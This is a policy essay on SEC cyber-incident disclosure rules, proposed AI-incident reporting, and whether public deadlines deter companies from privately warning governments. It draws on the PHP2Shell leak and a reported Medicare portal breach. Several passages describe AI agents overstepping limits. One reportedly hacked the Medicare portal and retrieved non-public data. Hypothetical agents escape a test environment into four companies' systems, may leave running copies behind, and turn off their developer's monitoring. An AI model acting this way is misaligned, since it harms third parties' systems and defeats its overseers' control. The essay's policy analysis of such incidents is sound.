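A filing deadline arises only if someone else finds the flaw and uses it. On Thursday 11 March, a listed American insurer discovers intruders who got in through the flaw. On Monday 15 March it decides that the intrusion is material, so it must report by Friday 19 March, 12 days before the patch. A careful report would not name the program, but other attackers would still learn that someone had found a way in, and they could look up what software the insurer uses.

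This is the kind of delay that the Justice Department's guidelines most clearly support, because the attackers used a technique with no well-known remedy. A 30-day delay would run until 18 April, well past the release of the patch. But the insurer might not know enough to ask for one. Its investigators may not realise that the flaw is new, and they cannot know that a patch is coming. Someone at CISA or the FBI would have to connect the insurer's intrusion with the developer's warning within a few days, then either tell the insurer or start a request themselves.

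### The agent in four companies' systems

In the last case, the developer notices that one of its agents has left a test environment and entered the systems of four listed companies: an American web host, a German manufacturer, an Indian telephone company and an Australian hospital group. The developer cuts off the agent's access that evening, but it can't rule out that copies are still running on the companies' machines. It urgently needs to tell each company which passwords to cancel and which servers to check. That takes hours or perhaps a couple of days, so a US deadline of 9 March leaves ample time.

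The victims' own disclosure duties make it harder to keep the news quiet. Unless the German manufacturer qualifies for a delay under EU law, it may have to publish on Wednesday 3 March. The telephone company may have to notify the Indian government within six hours, under a rule that *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) calls "especially onerous". The American host has to report six days before the developer. A delay for the developer would not cover the host, which would need a finding about its own report. The Attorney General cannot postpone the German announcement.

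Informing each extra government also takes time. Healey quotes the US government's count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal agencies. Of the 22 agencies that require such reports, only three accept another agency's form. He argues that governments should first work out what decisions a report is meant to support, then set its deadline and contents accordingly. The SEC chose its deadline of four business days to suit the pricing of shares, not to help officials in four capitals agree on a plan.

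The more organisations know about an incident, the more likely one of them is to leak it. Suppose each organisation has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking on any given day. The chance that *n* organisations keep a secret for *d* days is then 0.999 raised to the power *n* × *d*. Twenty organisations would have an 82% chance of keeping it for ten days and a 55% chance of keeping it for 30. Two hundred organisations would have only a 14% chance of keeping it for ten days. The 0.1% is invented, and organisations differ a great deal in how well they keep secrets, but the calculation shows why it is hard to keep an incident secret for long when many organisations know about it.

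### How word of the PHP flaws escaped

In October 2026, defenders of much of the web had to deal with a leak of this kind. PHP, a programming language, runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024, but nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif built working attacks with help from AI. The two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without a password.

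Calif told the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, and months of private coordination followed to get fixes to the largest web hosts before their public release on 21 October. At least one government was involved, since Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, later spoke of a "planning process before the release of the patch". The foundation has no shareholders, so no securities deadline affected the timetable.

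On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News published the PHP flaws' official identifiers, which were supposed to stay secret until the fixes were out. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post exaggerated the flaws' severity and gave the wrong release date. The PHP team confirmed that fixes would come at 14:00 GMT the next day, but reserved the right to publish sooner if details got out or attacks began. Cybersecurity agencies in the EU and the UK told organisations to prepare, and the EU's response team added that anyone who could not patch immediately should consider disconnecting their applications from public networks. *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a statement from the EU's cybersecurity agency that the fixes came out at 13:40, 20 minutes early.

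Many organisations were not ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026) reports that the leak led some to shut down their websites as a precaution. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026). Banks and airlines in Japan also took services offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to check whether it was installed.

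Attackers were quick to try the flaws. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) gives figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by early on 22 October. The hourly rate therefore rose roughly a hundredfold when the fixes came out. This suggests that the official release prompted far more attacks than the forum post did, probably because attackers could compare the old code with the new to see what had changed.

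Far fewer attacks succeeded, and on 22 October officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they had not seen one work. Caspers had expected attackers to move much faster and thought the flaws were harder to exploit than they had looked. However, one security start-up told reporters that it had built a working attack in less than a day. On 28 October, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. The danger also lasted well beyond October. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that one of PHP's newest fixes corrected an incomplete fix from October.

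Some attackers knew of the flaws before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October, three days before the forum post. Whittaker thinks skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. He still concludes that the private coordination worked, because the embargo largely held and the mass break-ins he had expected did not follow. He adds that defenders were lucky the flaws were hard to exploit.

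### Australia's late warning

OpenAI failed in the opposite way when it warned Australia late about the June 2026 Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of the story from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament in November. Two of the later dates come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays Guardian reporting.

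| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach while reviewing old test and training runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI, because nobody at the agency read the email that day |
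| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team found the email in its daily check of the inbox | The team |
| 15 September | The team confirmed the flaw, and the agency notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and electronic intelligence agency | Two agencies |
| About 19 September | The warning reached the prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute | Senior government |
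| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details | Senior government |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations | The public |

Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, then turned to the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

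For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days before it sent the email. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before it sent the agencies a full report. It now accepts that it should have passed on its early findings. A two-line warning in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the flaw. Its staff were working on repairs by 14 September, so the flaw had probably been open to other attackers for almost three months.

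The Australian government then took about nine days to pass the warning from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. OpenAI added to the delay by sending a report about its own agent to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. But the agency also waited to confirm the flaw before escalating the report. If the developer in the agent timeline emailed an Australian agency on Tuesday 2 March and the warning moved at the same speed, the prime minister's office would hear of it on Thursday 11 March, two days after the American host had to publish.

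OpenAI was not listed, and even if it had been, it probably would not have filed a report. The agent had endangered Services Australia's systems rather than OpenAI's, and few investors would have cared about a statistics portal. Victims of a breach, even national governments, therefore cannot rely on securities filings to learn about it. If OpenAI had been listed and had judged the breach material on 12 August, its report would have been due on Tuesday 18 August, 23 days before it sent the email, and Australian ministers might have learned about the breach from a filing in Washington.

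OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), Albanese said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

### When a short silence helps

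Secrecy helps most when someone can use the time to remove the danger. The large web hosts could install PHP fixes before attacks multiplied, and Whittaker believes this probably saved many servers. In the theft timeline, a few weeks of silence would be valuable while the Dutch police had a server to raid, but much less valuable if nobody had any idea where the weights were.

The risk of panic is a weaker reason for silence, at least outside banking. When Northern Rock's customers learned of its emergency loan, they had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. The organisations that took websites offline in October lost some business and then came back online. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. Perhaps parts of it did, but the EU's experts had advised disconnecting servers that could not be patched.

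Early publicity helps most when nobody can list the people at risk. OpenAI knew whose portal its agent had entered, so a phone call in August would have protected Services Australia almost as well as a public announcement. But a developer whose model can help criminals attack hospitals cannot call every hospital. Publicity would also reach governments that the United States might not warn. US officials would probably call the Netherlands about a server in Rotterdam, but they might be slower to call a rival whose hospitals faced the same attacks.

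Publicity also makes it harder for officials to suppress bad news or time it for their own convenience. In the Australian messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Some of the silence that September was reasonable, because the agency was still fixing the flaw. But the public learned of the staff's worries only because a senator asked for the documents, and a government that controls the timing of an announcement will not always use the delay to fix the problem.

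Outsiders may notice problems that insiders have missed. Arnold and Llerena point out that most of the experts who worked out what the Hugging Face breach meant were outside government, and they could do so because the companies had published an account of it. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers had known about the bug since 2024. They might have fixed it sooner if other engineers had been able to question the view that it was harmless. But publishing an unfixed bug might equally have helped an attacker exploit it, so this supports consulting more people in private as much as telling everyone.

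Secrecy also protects people only while attackers don't know the secret, and those keeping it may be unable to tell whether attackers do. The PHP team was prepared to publish early if attacks began. Amazon's systems had already recorded an attempt on 17 October, although Amazon may not have recognised it until later. For the next four days, at least one attacker knew about the flaws while most people running PHP servers had no fix and, until the forum post, no warning.

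## Do disclosure duties discourage early private warnings?

Securities law allows a listed company to tell the FBI about an incident before it tells shareholders. Its managers may hold back if they fear that a warning will lead to earlier public disclosure or make a delay harder to defend. They may warn the FBI early if they expect to disclose the incident anyway and think they will need the government's help first.

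### How a public duty could deter a private call

Suppose the developer calls the FBI on Monday 1 March but does not decide until Wednesday 31 March that the theft is material. A shareholder's lawyer could use the dated call, in which the company's own staff described the danger, to argue that the company delayed unreasonably. Without the call, the lawyer would have to rely on server alerts and internal emails, which would usually show much the same dates. The call therefore adds less to the evidence than an executive might fear. It would matter most if the internal records were vague and the call was alarming.

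The call may also lead the company to determine materiality sooner, because the FBI may know facts that make the incident look worse. A company that would rather stay uncertain therefore has a reason not to call. Faegre Drinker's *DOJ and FBI Issue New Guidelines for Delayed Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2023), a law firm's note, says the government's request for early contact may pose a dilemma for some companies.

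A warning also gives more people the chance to leak. If the news gets out, the company may have to publish sooner than it planned, particularly if its shares also trade in the EU, where a leak ends the right to delay.

The last deterrent takes effect before anyone considers calling a government. If lawyers tell engineers not to speculate in writing about what a thief took, the security team has less to give the FBI, and managers may learn less too. OpenAI took almost two months to connect its agents' activity with the Hugging Face breach, even though it was a private company. Such connections would be harder to make at a company whose engineers wrote less down.

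Consulting lawyers and insurers also takes time, as five financial trade associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), complain in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). They add that an insurer might later refuse a claim on the grounds that an early public filing showed the company knew of the risk. A private warning might raise the same worry if the insurer could obtain a copy.

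### Why the duty can also bring the call forward

A company that wants a national-security delay has to persuade the FBI and the Justice Department before its report is due. Item 1.05, which requires the report, therefore gives the company another reason to call them. According to The Record, the FBI advises every listed company to get to know the cyber squad at its local field office before an incident occurs. This is sensible because a company that has never spoken to the FBI would have to explain the whole incident on the day it asked for a delay.

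A delay also keeps the company in contact with officials. Under the Department of Justice guidelines, the agency that recommended a delay should tell the company to keep reporting any new information about the danger. A developer with a 30-day delay would therefore probably keep talking to officials for that month, which it might not have done otherwise.

A company gains less from secrecy if it must soon disclose an incident anyway. Consumer Reports' *Letter in Opposition to the Petition for Rulemaking* (2025), which three other groups also signed, makes a similar argument about extortion, saying that hackers gain little by threatening to reveal an attack the company is already legally required to disclose. If the developer's report is due on Thursday 11 March, hiding the theft from the FBI keeps it secret for ten days at most. Officials who first read about the theft in a public filing would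 probably also be slower to trust the company next time.

The prospect of a delay will encourage companies to call early only if they believe they can get one. The associations write that the process burdens companies "without reliably preventing harmful disclosures", and that a government shutdown could make it even harder to get a decision within four business days. If companies' lawyers agree, the prospect of a delay will not persuade many companies to call early.

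### What a warning might cost

A simple model shows how these incentives compare. Take the developer worth $1.5 trillion, and suppose that publicity about an incident would reduce its value by 3%, or $45 billion. If it stays silent, there is a 50% chance that the incident becomes public anyway. If it privately warns a government, the chance rises to 55%. The expected cost of the warning is the extra probability multiplied by the cost of publicity:

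0.05 × $45 billion = $2.25 billion

The company gains financially from warning only if it expects more than $2.25 billion in return. The table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Assumption | Expected cost of warning | Expected gain from warning | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $2.25 billion | None | −$2.25 billion |
| Better confidentiality: a warning adds one percentage point instead of five | $0.45 billion | None | −$0.45 billion |
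| Unreliable delay: officials approve 20% of requests | $2.25 billion | $0.9 billion | −$1.35 billion |
| Reliable delay: officials approve 80% of requests | $2.25 billion | $3.6 billion | +$1.35 billion |
| $4 million fine for silence | $2.25 billion | $1.2 million | About −$2.25 billion |
| $10 billion fine for silence | $2.25 billion | $3 billion | +$0.75 billion |
| Useful help: one point more chance of recovering a stolen model | $2.25 billion | $3 billion | +$0.75 billion |
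| The incident will become public whatever the company does | None | None | Zero |

The rows on delay are based on the assumptions that a company must warn early to get a delay and that the extra time cuts the cost of publicity by a fifth, or $9 billion, because the company can announce a repair along with the problem. The company has a 50% chance of having to disclose, so at an 80% approval rate the possibility of a delay is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × $9 billion, or $3.6 billion. At a 20% approval rate, the gain no longer covers the cost of the warning.

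The rows on fines assume a 30% chance that the government catches a silent company. A fine of $4 million, the amount Unisys paid over its misleading statements, makes almost no difference to the company's decision. The fine would have to exceed $7.5 billion to change that decision on its own. Better confidentiality would lower the threshold to $1.5 billion, still far more than the SEC charged any company in the SolarWinds cases. A government that relied on penalties would probably do better to threaten something else the company values, such as its federal contracts or its executives' jobs.

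In this model, better confidentiality removes most of the cost of a warning but never makes one profitable on its own, so the company still needs another reason to call. The best reason may be practical help. If losing its best AI model would cost the developer $300 billion, a fifth of its value, then raising the chance that the FBI recovers the files by one percentage point is worth $3 billion.

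Several of these assumptions are doubtful. Block found no average fall in the share prices of large companies that reported cyberattacks, so $45 billion may be much too high for an ordinary incident. Even if the company kept quiet, some of the fall would happen once investors noticed the lost customers. Managers may also care more about their own jobs and the chance of having to testify than about either figure.

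Ordinary leaks, which can happen with any secret, also account for some of the five percentage points. If they account for two, the disclosure duty accounts for the other three, and its share of the expected cost is $1.35 billion.

### The incident that must come out anyway

The last row of the table contains the main objection to the idea that disclosure duties deter private warnings. A company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident whether or not it has warned anyone. If it intends to obey the law, a private warning cannot make disclosure more likely, though a leak might make it earlier. A company that stays silent to avoid a report it already owes is trying to break the rule, and regulators have little reason to see it as a drawback that a warning would make this harder.

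The objection holds for the clear cases. It is weaker for incidents that may or may not be material, where the company doesn't know whether it will have to report and a private warning could decide the matter. It is weakest for incidents that are probably immaterial but embarrassing. The developer whose agent turned off its monitoring for an hour could lawfully say nothing in public, so a leak could cause publicity it would otherwise have avoided. It would also gain little from giving a warning, since it would have no filing to delay and no theft for the FBI to investigate.

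Disclosure duties are therefore likely to deter private warnings about near misses the most, but governments may want to hear about near misses more than about ordinary thefts.

### Cyberattacks that companies kept quiet

The best evidence that companies hide bad news of this kind predates Item 1.05. Accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne examined 276 cyberattacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarise the work in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then revealed it. They put attacks that the company described or treated as immaterial in a separate group.

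| | Disclosed by the company | Withheld, then revealed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 143 | 47 |
| Average share-price change over about three days | −0.33% | −1.47% |
| Average share-price change over a month | −0.72% | −3.56% |
| Average severity, on a scale from 0 to 10 | 4.32 | 4.92 |

The researchers conclude that companies tend to disclose the milder attacks and hide the worse ones. They also estimate how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose an attack. In their model, investors who suspect a silent company of hiding an attack mark down its shares by the probability that it is hiding one, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager discloses any loss smaller than that markdown, because disclosure then lowers the share price less than silence does.

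If the disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and this cut-off, the cut-off is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. That is about 40% of the average hidden loss, which was 3.56%. On these assumptions, managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is a 40% chance that one has happened.

This gives a manager who hopes to stay silent a reason to avoid private warnings, since a rumour from a government office could raise investors' suspicions above 40%. But the study measured whether companies stayed silent towards investors, and a company can do that while cooperating fully with the FBI, as AT&T and F5 later did. The researchers found no case among the 47 in which law enforcement had asked the company to keep quiet. They did not establish how many of the companies had privately told the authorities.

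The gap between the two groups may also partly reflect which hidden attacks were discovered. The study could include a hidden attack only if someone eventually revealed it, and severe attacks are more likely to come out than mild ones, so it may have missed many mild attacks. The fall in share prices could also include a penalty for the concealment itself, though the researchers got similar results when they tried to allow for this. The difference in severity scores is small and statistically weak.

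The researchers think fear of lawsuits probably explains most of the silence, because investors and customers sue after almost every disclosed attack. They also found that more stock-market analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks, 14 on average against 10. Dozens of analysts would follow a listed AI developer, so it may have more trouble keeping incidents secret than most of the companies in the study did.

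A clear duty to disclose seems to change how managers behave. In a follow-up study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of a cyberattack before disclosing it when state law clearly required disclosure than when disclosure was left to their discretion. Item 1.05 falls somewhere between the two, because it sets a strict deadline but lets the company judge whether an incident is material.

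### What happened when mines had to tell investors

US mining offers a test of what securities filings add when the government already knows about a danger. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, listed companies that own mines have had to include safety violations and injuries in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K when they receive an "imminent danger order", which indicates a particularly serious safety breach. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the industry's safety regulator, already published this information on its website.

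*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. The new filings led to about 11% fewer safety citations and 13% fewer injuries, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where some of the researchers worked. Productivity fell by 0.9%, probably because safety takes time.

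Investors reacted more strongly to the filings than to the regulator's website. The median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse when a citation appeared in a Form 8-K as well as on the website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in a Form 8-K as when it appeared only on the website. Christensen and colleagues suggest that the filings made investors more aware of safety problems.

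This supports the assumption that publicity in a securities filing is costly to a company, even when the facts are already public. For the $1.5 trillion developer, 1.4% would be $21 billion, though a mining company's shares are at best a rough guide to the developer's. The study also found a benefit that the decision model leaves out. A company that expects to tell investors about its failures has a reason to prevent them, so a disclosure duty could reduce the number of emergencies even if it made some companies slower to report the rest.

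The study offers less evidence on private warnings, because mine owners had little control over what the regulator knew. Government inspectors write the citations and imminent danger orders. Mines report their own injuries, however, so some of the 13% fall in injuries could in principle be due to mines reporting fewer of them. The fall in citations makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

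The mining result is most encouraging for dangers that a government can find for itself, but no inspector checks AI developers' data centres for agents that have switched off their monitoring. If officials depend on the developer to tell them, the same pressure from investors could lead it either to prevent an incident or to hide one.

### Do banks share less because of the rule?

In a May 2025 petition asking the SEC to withdraw Item 1.05, the five associations argue more directly that public disclosure "risks chilling candid internal communications and routine information sharing" (SIFMA, *Petition for Rulemaking*, 2025).

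The associations' main evidence concerns the SEC's investigators. InvestmentNews' *Rethink cybersecurity disclosure rule, SIFMA urges SEC* (2025) quotes the petition's claim that enforcement staff had recently requested "extensive records of all communications about the incident" in some cases, and that the SEC might judge these communications unfairly in hindsight. The quoted passage does not name the companies or give their number. The associations' press release, SIFMA's *SEC Cyber Disclosure Rule Endangers Victims and Fails to Advance Investor Protections* (2025), says employees "may hesitate" to report or discuss cyber risks internally.

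The mechanism is plausible, since an engineer who knows that the SEC might read every message will choose words more carefully. But a request for records is only evidence of a reason to share less and does not establish that anyone did. The associations could have strengthened their case by counting the warnings their members sent to government or to each other before and after December 2023.

Banks are also an unusual case, which limits what their experience can show about AI developers. The associations count at least ten separate requirements for financial institutions to report cyber incidents confidentially to federal agencies. A bank that kept quiet about a serious attack would often break one of those rules, so the SEC's rule could mainly reduce the information banks share voluntarily. AI developers have far fewer such duties and are freer to say nothing.

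The same associations have also blamed other causes for a chill. In March 2025 they and seven other industry groups warned Congress that letting the 2015 information-sharing act lapse "risks creating a chilling effect", according to American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*. Counting warnings before, during and after the act's brief lapse that autumn would help show whether companies care more about legal protection or about the SEC. The associations have objected to rules on confidential reports as well as public ones. A month before the letter to Congress, four of the five asked CISA to withdraw and rewrite its draft rule on confidential reports because of its breadth and burden, as SIFMA's *Financial Trades Urge CISA to Rescind and Revise Overly Broad Cyber Reporting* (2025) records. Paperwork could deter voluntary reports too, and Healey ranks cyber reporting among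 the most burdensome regulations.

The consumer groups' reply is not much better supported. Consumer Reports argues that Item 1.05 does not discourage communication because Gerding's June 2024 statement explained how companies can share information without breaching Regulation FD, the rule on selective disclosure. That should reassure a company worried about breaking that rule, but it does not address an engineer's fear that the SEC or a shareholder's lawyer will read old emails.

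The groups also cite a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which only 28% of companies hit by ransomware called law enforcement. They reason that public disclosure can rarely disrupt an investigation if most victims never contact law enforcement. But the low figure could also mean that fear of publicity deters victims from calling. Without a comparable figure from before the rule, the survey cannot show whether the rule made companies more or less willing to call.

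Their letter also relies on a security executive's observation that, by February 2025, nobody had sued because of the new disclosures. Investors have since sued F5 over a breach it reported under Item 1.05, so companies now have a better reason to worry about what is in their records.

Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that supported mandatory incident reporting, offers a better answer to the associations. He told American Banker that they treat private sharing and public disclosure as substitutes when the two are complementary. Private sharing gives defenders technical detail, while public disclosure informs investors about risk. The two do provide different information, and a company can do both, but that doesn't settle whether a duty to disclose publicly makes companies share less privately.

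If fear of SEC investigations discourages sharing, the effect should have weakened recently. The SEC started only five corporate enforcement actions in the first half of its 2026 financial year, according to InvestmentNews. But shareholders can still sue, and a careful lawyer will consider that a future SEC may be stricter.

### The missing evidence on AI companies

None of this research measures whether Item 1.05 changed how often, or how early, companies privately warn governments. The University of Washington thesis and the study by Allmendinger and colleagues cover only public disclosures. Researchers can't see private warnings because the calls are confidential, and that confidentiality encourages companies to make them.

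The few cases involving AI developers do not clearly show whether disclosure duties discourage early private warnings. OpenAI had no securities filing to worry about, yet it delayed telling Australia about the Medicare breach while it finished investigating. Companies can evidently be slow for ordinary reasons, so a similar delay at a listed developer would not necessarily be due to securities law.

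The cryptography warnings are evidence against this deterrent effect. Anthropic told the US government about its discoveries in the months around its share offering, when it had unusually strong reasons to worry about lawsuits. Google, whose parent company has been listed for two decades, reportedly took part too. The risk of a leak did not stop either company. But Item 1.05 did not cover these discoveries, so neither company faced the deadline that is supposed to deter such warnings. The discoveries were also impressive, not just alarming, and a developer might find it much harder to report that its own agent had deceived it.

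The FBI and CISA probably hold the records that could settle the question. Item 1.05 began to apply to smaller listed companies about six months after larger ones, and it never applied to private companies. If the rule deters private warnings, large listed companies should have started contacting the agencies later or less often in the first half of 2024, while the other two groups did not change. If the prospect of delaying public disclosure encourages earlier warnings, the large companies should have contacted the agencies sooner. The findings would mostly concern ransomware and stolen customer data, because very few AI developers were listed at the time.

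## How could the rules be changed?

Five financial trade associations want the SEC to abolish Item 1.05, the requirement to report a material cyberattack within four business days. Four researchers at the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, want the SEC to add a similar requirement for AI. Either change would affect how soon the public hears of an AI emergency and how willing a developer is to warn a government first, though neither group designed its proposal for such emergencies.

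### Repealing or narrowing the cyber rule

The associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to drop the public deadline for reporting serious attacks, and repeated the request in a joint letter in April 2026. If the SEC agreed, a company could report a serious attack under Item 8.01, which is for optional news, or in its next periodic report. In the letter, which SIFMA published, the associations argue that the deadline leaves companies and agencies such as CISA less time to assess an attack and tell others what to look for before the attackers are alerted. The same groups want Congress to keep the 2015 information-sharing act, which provides a private channel for sharing information, according to American Banker.

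Repeal would remove the deadline of Thursday 11 March 2027 for the developer with the stolen model. If its next quarterly report were due seven weeks after the discovery, it might be able to keep quiet until 19 April, as long as it said nothing misleading and met its stock exchange's rules. That would give the Dutch police time for their raid without anyone having to persuade the Attorney General to allow a delay. If the developer were also listed in Amsterdam, European law would still require it to publish or to justify a delay.

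Repeal might not lead to more private warnings. In the earlier model of a company's incentives, which uses invented numbers, a warning cost the developer $2.25 billion. Ordinary leaks might account for $0.9 billion of that and the disclosure duty for the rest. Repeal would remove the duty's share, but also the prospect of an official delay, which is one reason to call the FBI. A warning would then cost the developer $0.9 billion, which is better for it than the present rule only if officials approve fewer than 30% of requests for a delay. The associations say their experience "over the last 18 months" shows that the delay is unreliable, but they do not say how many requests officials refused.

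Consumer Reports and three other groups oppose the petition. The best argument on their side comes from the research on attacks between 2010 and 2015, which suggests that companies tended to hide their more damaging attacks when no federal rule set a deadline. The associations point out that companies now often disclose attacks voluntarily, and count about 50 cyber filings under Item 8.01 since SEC staff clarified its use in May 2024, while filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025. But the companies that filed voluntarily knew they would have to file under Item 1.05 if the incident proved material, and some might have said nothing without that requirement.

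If the SEC keeps the rule, the associations want a narrower definition of a cybersecurity incident, based on one that banking regulators use. The table shows how their main proposals could affect an AI developer.

| Proposed change | Possible effect on an AI developer |
|---|---|
| An incident counts only if it does actual harm and materially disrupts or degrades the business, or is reasonably likely to | A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The developer's services keep running, so it could argue that it has nothing to report. |
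| Related events no longer count together | The developer could assess each thing its agents did separately, and find each one immaterial. |
| Only systems within the company's control count | A theft from a rented cloud server might fall outside the rule. |

The banking definition suits banks, whose customers suffer at once if they cannot make payments. But an AI developer's worst incident might not interrupt anything. After a theft that interrupted nothing, the narrower rule would make premature publicity less likely, but investors might not hear of the theft for months.

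The associations also want the SEC to confirm that the legal protection for forward-looking statements covers cyber reports. They accept that it already applies in general, so confirmation would change little. The protection could cover the developer's prediction that the theft will not reduce sales, but not its statement about which files the thief took.

### The SEC's response so far

The SEC had apparently neither granted nor rejected the petition by early December 2026. In May, the SEC's page for the petition showed its title but no decision.

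In January, however, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, gave the associations a chance to argue for changes. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he asked the public how the SEC could stop its rules on company reports from requiring immaterial information, and the joint letter was a response. The agency then planned to propose a "Rationalization of Disclosure Practices" in October, according to a summary of its agenda by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2026). *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies*, a September forecast by the law firm Hunton, lists cybersecurity among the topics the proposal might cover.

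That proposal does not seem to have appeared by early December. On 13 November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to a different set of disclosures, on executive and director pay.

Hunton expects the proposal to deal with Regulation S-K. Item 1.05 is part of Form 8-K, but it takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from Regulation S-K, so the SEC could narrow the four-day rule without amending the form. It would normally have to publish a draft and consider comments first. When the SEC (2026) proposed in May to rescind its climate disclosure rules, it allowed 60 days for comments. Item 1.05 will therefore probably stay in force for at least the first few months of 2027.

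### A new item for AI incidents

In October 2025, Strauss and colleagues proposed adding an item to Form 8-K for material AI incidents and a section on AI to the annual report. In that section, a company would explain who oversees its AI, how it tests and monitors its systems, and which outside models, data and cloud providers it depends on. The researchers want the SEC to begin by issuing guidance on how the existing rules apply to AI. This guidance would not be binding but could influence what companies file.

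To support their case, they collected 7,856 current reports on Form 8-K that mentioned AI, filed by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as contracts and financial results, and few discussed safety. An AI model classified the tone of those with enough text as positive in two-thirds of cases and negative in 18%. Companies seem to use Form 8-K mainly to tell investors good news about AI, although the data do not show how many material incidents they left out.

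The proposed item would apply when an AI system's change or failure had "a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance, or financial results". The examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of an outside model that a product depends on. A developer would no longer have to ask whether its agent's behaviour was "unauthorized" or whose computers the agent had endangered. If OpenAI had been listed in July 2026, it would have had to consider reporting the Hugging Face breach even if its agents had not damaged its own systems, because the breach led it to delay important training runs.

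The item would still miss many events that a government would want to know about. An agent might turn off its developer's monitoring for an hour, or a developer might find a dangerous capability in testing and block it before release, without meaningfully affecting the business. *Quality over Quantity* (Social Science Research Council, 2025), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests that companies watch for warning signs such as weaker safeguards or a rise in successful "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company's lawyers would consider filing a report when these signs appeared, but the signs alone would not require one.

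Strauss and colleagues do not propose a national security delay. An AI item would need one, and copying the existing provision would not be enough, because it postpones only the disclosure required by Item 1.05. If a developer's agent took over the developer's own research cluster, the event could be both a cybersecurity incident and an AI incident. If the Attorney General postponed only the cyber report, the developer might still have to describe the same event under the AI item four business days after determining that it was material. A single finding by the Attorney General would therefore have to cover both reports.

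The Justice Department would also need new examples of when publication is dangerous, since its current ones mostly involve hackers. A company's report might, for instance, show criminals how to repeat a dangerous use of a model. The FBI knows a lot about hackers but would probably need help from CAISI, the government body that tests AI models, to judge such a case within days.

The immediate obstacle to the proposal is Atkins. According to the joint letter, he declined in December 2025 to require specific disclosures about AI because he believed existing rules already cover whatever is material. The more serious objection for AI emergencies is that the item would set a deadline for publicly disclosing accidents that a developer can now discuss privately with a government for weeks. Without a workable way to delay disclosure, it would make premature publicity more likely. It would probably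 have a mixed effect on private warnings, as with Item 1.05, with doubtful cases the most likely to go unreported.

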